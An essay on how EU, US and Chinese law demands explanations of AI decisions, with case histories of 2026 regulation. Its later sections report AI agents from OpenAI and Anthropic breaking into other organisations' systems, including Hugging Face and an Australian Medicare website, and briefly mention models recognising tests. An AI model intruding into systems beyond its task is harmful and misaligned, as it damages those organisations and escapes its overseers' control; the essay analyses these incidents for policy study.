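The AI Act also requires developers to make high-risk systems understandable to the organisations that use them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, gives opacity and complexity as the reason and states that these organisations should be able to understand how the system works. The binding text is weaker, as the European Commission's *Article 13* requires only enough transparency for users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce it, and foreseeable risks. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that a system without that ability can comply.

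A loan officer might read in the bank's instructions that 8 in 100 past borrowers with a score of 600 defaulted, and that the model is less accurate for people under 25. She could then interpret a score of 600 and know when to be careful with it, without understanding how the network calculated it. A large neural network can comply with Article 13 if judges read it this way, but most would probably fail if judges followed the preamble and required users to understand how the system works.

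For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the main duty is documentation. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to record how they trained and tested a model and what the evaluations found, and to give these records to regulators on request. They must also help companies that build on the model understand its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires developers to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Developers of freely available open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

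Developers of the largest models have further duties. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold now under review. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires developers of such models to evaluate them, deliberately try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The article doesn't mention interpretability, but evaluations must use protocols that reflect "the state of the art". If regulators came to regard experiments like Anthropic's on test recognition as part of the state of the art, developers might have to do them without any change in the law.

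The 2026 amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces many of these rules. The European Parliament and Council now allow it to inspect offices, question staff, appoint outside auditors, and order companies to give it access to certain AI systems and explain them. These powers cover systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several countries had not yet appointed theirs.

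A company that gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a fine. If an official asked why a chatbot had recommended a dangerous medicine, the developer's most accurate answer might be that it doesn't know. The amendments don't specify whether the office should treat this as a complete answer, but penalizing it would encourage developers to invent an explanation.

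| What the law demands | EU provisions | When they apply | Can a large neural network meet the demand today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision to the person affected | GDPR Articles 15 and 22; AI Act Article 86 | GDPR since 2018; Article 86 since 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is uncertain | Partly: a company can test and report what would have changed the result, but can't explain the whole procedure |
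| Make a system understandable to those who operate it | AI Act Article 13 | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Probably, if knowing what the output means and how reliable it is counts as enough |
| Document a model for the regulator | AI Act Article 53 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Yes |
| Submit a model to testing and audit | AI Act Articles 55 and 75a | Article 55 since 2 August 2025; the AI Office's new powers since summer 2026 | Yes for tests and records, but no audit can establish that a model has no hidden faults |

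### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be the actual ones, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can cite "length of residence", for example, without saying that she had moved too recently. American law therefore requires less detail than the Austrian ruling.

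The commentary also suggests ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to give. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The choice of average can change which reasons the lender gives, as these invented figures show.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
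|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Debts | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| Time at address | 5 | 10 | 9 |

Her largest shortfall is on debts (14 points) when she is compared with all applicants, but on income (12 points) when she is compared with those who barely passed. The lender may use either method, so it could lawfully give her either factor as the main reason. SHAP involves a similar choice of reference group, so American credit law seems well suited to attribution. A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, but attribution can rank the factors much as the commentary describes.

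The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was more sceptical of post-hoc explanations in a 2022 circular. It told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also noted that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders might be unable to validate the approximation if the model was hard to interpret. The circular is only guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw by itself, but the statute requires lenders to give specific reasons.

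In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also issued guidance asking banks to have people independent of a model's developers review its design, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. A bank can monitor an opaque network's predictions as easily as a simple model's, but reviewing the network's design is much harder if nobody can say what relationships it has learned. Supervisors can revise or replace such guidance without Congress, so its protection is less lasting than the credit law's.

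### Frontier laws, research and China

American states have begun to regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These developers must also disclose how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It also requires safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a developer to explain how its model computes an answer.

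The federal government has treated interpretability as a research problem. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, and that this makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It called for an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This places no duty on companies to explain their models' outputs, but such a duty would do little good while nobody knows how to fulfil it.

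China has gone further in what it asks developers to tell the regulator. Its 2023 rules on generative AI allow officials to require an explanation of a model's training data and of the mechanism of its algorithm. Taken literally, that is close to a legal demand for interpretability, though in practice a developer can respond with documentation of the network's architecture and how it was trained. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also gives people rights similar to those in the GDPR. They can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse a decision that a company makes by automated means alone.

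### One loan refusal under three laws

Suppose a woman earns 30,000 euros a year, owes 12,000, and asks a bank for a loan. The bank's neural network refuses her without any human involvement. Attribution software compares her with the average applicant and assigns −40 to her debts, −25 to her income and −5 to her time at her address. She asks the bank why it refused her.

In the EU, those three numbers alone would probably not satisfy Article 15. She can see from them which data counted, but not what would have changed the result. Nor can the bank, because a credit of −40 doesn't establish that owing slightly less would have helped, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved. The bank could use the numbers as a starting point and test different debts in the model. If it finds that the network would have accepted her with debts of 8,000 euros and everything else unchanged, it can tell her so, and a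 regulator can check the claim. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of account. It only describes the decision the bank made, though, and doesn't guarantee her a loan once she has paid off 4,000 euros, since the bank may have retrained the network by then.

If a loan officer had made the final decision, the applicant might have to rely on Article 86. The bank would need to tell her what part the network played and could perhaps present debts and income as the main elements of the decision. Attribution put into plain words might then be enough, but judges may require the bank to give the real main elements, not merely plausible ones.

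In the United States, the bank could turn the two largest numbers into standard reasons such as "excessive obligations in relation to income". This would probably satisfy Regulation B if debts and income really were the principal reasons. The bank wouldn't have to tell her about the 8,000 euros, although that would be the most useful information for her. In China she could also demand an explanation, but the law doesn't specify its form, so it's unclear whether attribution would be enough.

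The bank would find it harder to explain a refusal by a language model. If the model wrote an explanation after refusing the loan, that would be weak evidence of the principles it had actually applied, because models often leave out factors that affected their decisions. The bank could instead run the application 50 times unchanged and 50 times with lower debts. If the model refused 45 times in the first set and 5 times in the second, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that her debts had made a large difference.

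### Whether explanation duties protect people

Some legal scholars think explanations are the wrong remedy. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation could give people an illusion of control, because few have the time or expertise to use it. They thought other parts of the GDPR, such as its rules on impact assessments and certification, might do more to improve the systems. London's argument for judging medical AI by its results also supports relying less on explanations. Companies also write their own explanations, and have a reason to choose the ones least likely to provoke complaints.

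Explanations to individuals are especially poor at exposing discrimination. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 6 in 100 creditworthy women and 3 in 100 creditworthy men. Each refused woman receives a letter about her debts or income, and none of the letters reveals the difference between the two rates. A test on a thousand creditworthy people of each sex would find about 60 wrongful refusals of women and 30 of men, a gap too large to blame on chance. Such tests are hard to run, however, because a bank seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

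A person affected by a decision needs to know whether the system made a mistake in her case, but tests only measure how often it makes mistakes. The Court of Justice reasoned that the right to contest a decision can't fully protect people who don't understand the reasons for it, and BEUC makes the same argument about decisions by obscure algorithms. Suppose a credit bureau confuses a loan applicant with a namesake who owes 40,000 euros. The bank's model could pass every test and still refuse her. If the bank tells her that debts of 40,000 euros counted against her, she can see the mistake at once.

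People harmed by a decision need reasons for it even when the law lets them sue, because they must first suspect that something went wrong. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from the Austrian Sozialministerium, states that an explanation is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

I find this reply convincing as an argument for giving people reasons, but less convincing as an argument for interpretability. The namesake error is in the data, and a list of the data the bank used would reveal it even if nobody understood the network. Reasons about the network itself matter when the data are correct but the model uses them unfairly or unreasonably. Those are also the reasons a company is most likely to get wrong. A false reason could lead the applicant to drop a good complaint, or to spend a year paying off debts that had not affected the decision.

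Regulators could reduce that danger by checking explanations as well as requiring them. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the information it needs for its work. It could take a random sample of a bank's refusal letters, each stating a change that would have led to acceptance, and run the model with that change. If one letter in ten were false, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one:

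$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5 \text{ per cent}$$

This check can be done without understanding how the model works, but it requires access to the version that made the decisions, so the bank would have to keep that version.

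## Case histories of when governments acted

European officials gave opacity as a reason for regulating AI in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. In 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems, the American and Australian politicians who took up the subject talked mainly about safety, jobs, electricity and China. These cases are a partial test of three rival predictions about timing: that opacity hastens regulation by frightening people, that it delays regulation by leaving harm unproven, and that it matters little compared with accidents, elections and lobbying.

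### Opacity as a reason for the AI Act

The AI Act began with the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document dated 19 February 2020. The Commission was responding to a political commitment rather than an accident. Ursula von der Leyen had promised to propose AI legislation in her first hundred days as Commission president, and the White Paper came out on about the eightieth day.

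According to Hunton's *European Commission publishes plans for regulation of AI*, a law firm's summary, the Commission said AI could endanger rights such as non-discrimination and a fair trial, partly because of the "black box effect", which prevents people from checking the reasoning behind a decision. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* describes a more practical argument, that existing laws may be hard to enforce against systems that are opaque, complex, unpredictable and partly autonomous. For example, a woman may suspect that a bank's neural network refused her a loan because of her sex. Such discrimination was already illegal, but she can't show how the network used her data, and the bank may not know either.

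None of the rival predictions includes this reason for regulating. Officials can find that they can't apply the laws they already have, even if the public isn't afraid. The Commission did care about public feeling, but it worried that people who distrusted AI would not use it, rather than that they would demand a law. It said of AI that trustworthiness is "a prerequisite for its uptake", and expected clear rules to build trust and so speed up adoption.

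The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *A proposal for AI Change*, a law review article about the proposal, lists opacity as one of five troublesome characteristics of AI, along with complexity, autonomy, unpredictability and dependence on data. The Commission linked these characteristics to six problems: safety, fundamental rights, enforcement, legal uncertainty, mistrust and the risk that each country would make its own rules. Because all five characteristics appear together, the list doesn't show how much weight the Commission gave to opacity.

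Two features of the EU's proposed AI Act suggest that opacity was not decisive. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, the Act's first stated purpose was to improve the EU's internal market with uniform rules, which would have been a reason to legislate even if people could understand every AI system. The Commission also classified systems as high-risk by their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, so a readable model learned from data could face the same duties as a neural network.

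### Why the EU postponed its own rules

The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards or guidelines were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. The latest possible start dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

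Parliament and the Council made those two dates fixed and adopted the text in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Lenders therefore got sixteen extra months to comply, and must do so even if the standards are late again.

Lawmakers wanted companies to have standards before their legal duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* and the law firm Pinsent Masons. Standards turn a legal duty into steps a company can follow, such as which tests to run and which records to keep.

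Opacity may have contributed to the shortage of standards, because it is hard to specify how a company should make a system understandable when researchers disagree about the methods. But the stated reasons for the delay don't include this. The high-risk duties also cover areas such as data quality and record-keeping, and standards for those could run late even if every model were transparent. The delay also suited companies that wanted lighter rules, and politicians who gave in to lobbying might have cited the missing standards as their reason. Lawmakers did not justify the delay by saying that harm was unproven, as they would if opacity caused delay in the way its critics suppose.

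### Washington before and after the summer of 2026

In 2025 the main argument about AI in Congress was whether to stop states from regulating it. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing many state AI laws. *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that many opponents of the ban were worried about child safety and copyright, while its supporters wanted to encourage innovation and keep pace with China. The White House's AI Action Plan, also published in July, treated opacity as a problem for researchers.

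California and New York both adopted their laws on frontier models in 2025, so the incidents of the following summer can't have caused them. California's case also shows that a politician may accept some rules while the evidence is incomplete. Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill partly for lack of evidence, but a year later he signed a law that relies mainly on requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, which Casper and colleagues call process rules.

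After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, it was reported that Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

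Party leaders responded within days. On 14 September, Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called for immediate action to slow things down and protect Americans' health, safety and well-being, according to the NPR report *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (WYSO, 2026). The next day the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. In the quoted remarks, neither leader mentioned that developers can't explain their models.

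Opacity could still have influenced politicians through experts. Jeffries cited what "leading AI voices" were saying. Amodei, whose essay had appeared two days earlier, has long warned that developers don't understand their own models. Politicians may repeat an expert's conclusion without the reasons behind it, so a search of their speeches could underestimate the effect of opacity.

Congress did not act before most of its members left to campaign. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press said it committed them to "self-police" AI development, with internal controls and an outside auditor. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that an executive order in June had already told officials to develop a voluntary framework with developers, so the administration preferred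 voluntary arrangements before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The summer's incidents may have made an agreement more urgent, but they didn't persuade the president to accept binding rules.

### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects that people may care about for different reasons. A voter who objects to a data centre because of her electricity bill isn't objecting to the opacity of neural networks. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

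WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, rising utility bills and the safety of children who use chatbots. Better interpretability might ease only the last of these worries.

Some of the fastest action in November was on these other concerns. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on energy projects that would also protect consumers from the cost of powering data centres. After a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia drew attention to its sales to China, the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Two months earlier, the two politicians had disagreed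 about whether the government should slow AI down at all.

Proposals for frontier models address the fear of losing control more directly. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports, and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Other members of Congress wanted a compulsory "kill switch". The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell that includes enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five developers to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

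These proposals are some evidence for the theory that dread leads to strict rules, because Slovic counts lack of control as part of dread. But an agent that has just hacked a company gives people a reason to fear losing control even if they have never heard of opacity. The proposals would also be hard to pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities to override a veto. The election made Congress more likely to investigate AI companies, but its effect on the chances of regulation is less clear.

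### The breach of an Australian health website

Australia seems to be the clearest case of an accident leading to regulation. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. On 10 November the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and make safeguards compulsory. But it had promised AI legislation before it knew about the breach.

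Politicians had discussed such a law for years. When the government proposed mandatory guardrails in 2024, the industry minister, Ed Husic, said that Australians wanted stronger protections (Australian Government, 2024). TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that a Senate committee also asked for an AI law, partly because large companies lacked transparency about matters such as their use of Australian training data. This complaint is about secrecy rather than the opacity of the models, since companies know what data they used.

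On 15 July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced national standards for AI, which he expected to become law early in 2027. His *AI in Australia's interests* deals mostly with large data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. It also promises artists control over the use of their work. It mentions safety several times but not opacity, and it gives no detailed rules for the most capable models.

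In a television interview, the journalist Sarah Ferguson asked Albanese if voters' anxiety about jobs, communities and safety was behind the change of policy. He replied that the country could let AI take its course "without any control or regulation" or could shape it. He meant a government's control over social change, not a developer's control over its model, though the phrase sounds like the language of dread. Parliament then set up a committee on AI in August, again before the government knew about the breach.

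OpenAI found the breach in a review of past agent activity and recorded it by 12 August, but did not email the agency that runs the website until 10 September. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, officials wrote a briefing on 18 September that described the incident as "low impact" and without regulatory implications. The same day, a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was going to report it publicly. On 24 September, Albanese disclosed it at a press conference in New York, and the government set up a taskforce. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, still called the impact relatively minor.

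The parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies and early access to new models for security agencies, and cited the breach as proof that stronger safeguards were needed. The November announcement came 47 days after Albanese's press conference. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly.

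The breach seems to have changed the content of the government's planned legislation more than its timing. In July the government expected to legislate early in 2027, and in November it still planned to introduce its bills in 2027. The July plan was mainly about data centres and copyright, but the November plan added a regulator, penalties and duties for frontier developers. These duties might have appeared without the breach, since ministers had also promised in July to set out priorities for AI safety, but the committee and the ministers both cited the breach when they called for them.

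### Late reports and loaded computers

OpenAI's silence mattered to Australians about as much as the agent's behaviour. From the breach to the email took 83 days:

$$\underbrace{54}_{\text{before OpenAI's record}} + \underbrace{29}_{\text{before it told Australia}} = 83$$

A law that required companies to report an incident as soon as they found it could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. To shorten the 54 days, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better, which it could have done by checking what they did on the internet, without understanding their internal activity. At a hearing on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome a duty to report, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Such a duty would make companies more open about incidents without requiring them to interpret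 their models.

The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, came closest to mentioning opacity. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes him as saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government's review had suggested a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, under which a developer would be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps. Burke's remark suggests that he would not accept ignorance of the model as an excuse. This approach makes developers responsible for what they can't explain, without waiting for researchers to explain it. A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable for a model whose behaviour nobody could fully predict.

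Albanese said in November that the breach had minor direct effects, but that a similar one elsewhere might be more serious. Slovic expected this reaction to a small accident in a poorly understood system. But other features of the incident could explain the alarm. Medicare is a popular institution, a foreign company had kept quiet for weeks, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face. Many Australians would also have been angry if a foreign company's ordinary software had done the same.

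Albanese also gave a reason that had little to do with the breach. He took the American election results as support for the plan he had announced in July, and argued that AI companies would lose community support without a "social licence", meaning public acceptance of what they do. Like the European Commission in 2020, his government wanted people to trust AI partly so that the country could benefit more from it. It was also trying to persuade AI companies to train their models in Australia.

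### Public opinion and legislation

If opacity frightens people, that fear can affect when a law is passed only if politicians respond to it. Political scientists have studied how policy responds to public opinion on other subjects. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American public opinion with federal policy on 1,779 questions. After accounting for the preferences of rich people and organised interest groups, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that average and rich citizens usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. In a 2012 study of 39 policies in the American states, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, although it responded more strongly to opinion on prominent issues.

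These studies predate current AI laws, so they support only a general expectation that broad support for regulation may have little effect while few people consider the subject important. The American case fits this reasonably well. Most Americans already wanted more regulation before the summer of 2026, but the share who called AI a top issue rose sharply only that autumn, when politicians began to campaign on it. The sequence doesn't show which caused which, because voters may have begun to care about AI once politicians and journalists talked about it more.

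In Australia, an August 2026 survey found that 44 per cent of people saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The public was wary before it heard about the breach. Husic had cited public demand for protection two years earlier, but no law followed. Long-standing public concern can help explain why a government eventually acts, but not why it acts in a particular month.

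### How the predictions fared

| Decision or debate | What came shortly before | Main reasons officials gave | Was opacity among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU White Paper and proposal, 2020–21 | A new Commission president | Rights, safety, enforcement, trust, uniform rules | Yes |
| EU delay, proposed in November 2025 | A deadline for which standards were not ready | Time to prepare standards and guidelines | No |
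| US Congress, September to November 2026 | Hacking incidents, calls to slow down, elections | Safety, competition with China, jobs, electricity costs, children | Not in the leaders' remarks quoted above |
| Australian standards, July 2026 | Disputes over data centres and copyright | Energy, water, artists' rights, economic benefits, safety | No |
| Australian regulator, November 2026 | The Medicare breach | Security, late notification, public acceptance | Only indirectly, in Burke's remark |

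These cases give little support to the idea that opacity speeds up regulation by frightening people. If frightened voters had been demanding rules because nobody understands AI, politicians would have had good reason to repeat that argument, which VandeHei and Allen had made prominently in early September. Most of the politicians quoted here talked instead about what AI had done, or what it might do to jobs and electricity bills. The EU did cite opacity, but its officials were more concerned with enforcing the law and encouraging people to use AI than with calming public fear.

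The evidence that opacity causes delay is also weak. Lack of evidence contributed to the Californian veto in 2024. But Johnson still opposed a moratorium because of China after the summer's attacks had given Congress concrete examples of harmful behaviour, and better knowledge of how the agents worked would not have addressed that objection. Australia's ministers announced a regulator before they had a full account of why the agent had broken into the website.

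Accidents and changes of power best match the timing of government action, but they explain some decisions better than others. Von der Leyen's arrival explains when the Commission acted, but not why it cited opacity as a reason. The hacking incidents affected the United States and Australia at about the same time and involved models from the same companies, yet only Australia's government committed to binding national rules. The difference is probably political, since Albanese's government had already decided to legislate, while the Trump administration preferred voluntary agreements.

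The coincidence in time between incidents and decisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because incidents became so frequent. Suppose they come to light at random, once a fortnight on average. The chance that at least one will have done so in the thirty days before any given decision is

$$1 - e^{-30/14} \approx 0.88$$

In nearly nine cases out of ten, a government that ignored every incident would then still seem to have acted soon after one. The Australian case offers stronger evidence than timing alone, because officials cited a specific breach and changed their plans in ways that matched it.

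Officials' stated reasons are also limited evidence of why they acted. A politician who privately fears a technology that nobody understands may talk about electricity bills because voters understand them more easily, and one who wants to help a local industry may talk about safety. Records of private discussions would help. The Australian emails are useful for this reason, but they concern how officials handled the breach, not how ministers decided to create a regulator.

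The cases are also not independent. OpenAI's agents caused alarm in both the United States and Australia, and Albanese cited the American elections to support his own policy. The Australian committee recommended putting independent experts inside AI companies, which Amodei had proposed a month earlier. Because the three places influence each other, they provide less evidence than three that decided separately would. In all three places, governments had also taken up the subject. A fair test would include some places where equally opaque models led to no legislation.

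Even a much larger set of countries could not show whether opacity itself affected when governments passed laws, because all of them are dealing with the same opaque models. Finding out would require comparing them with a government that faced equally powerful AI whose makers could explain it, and no such AI exists.
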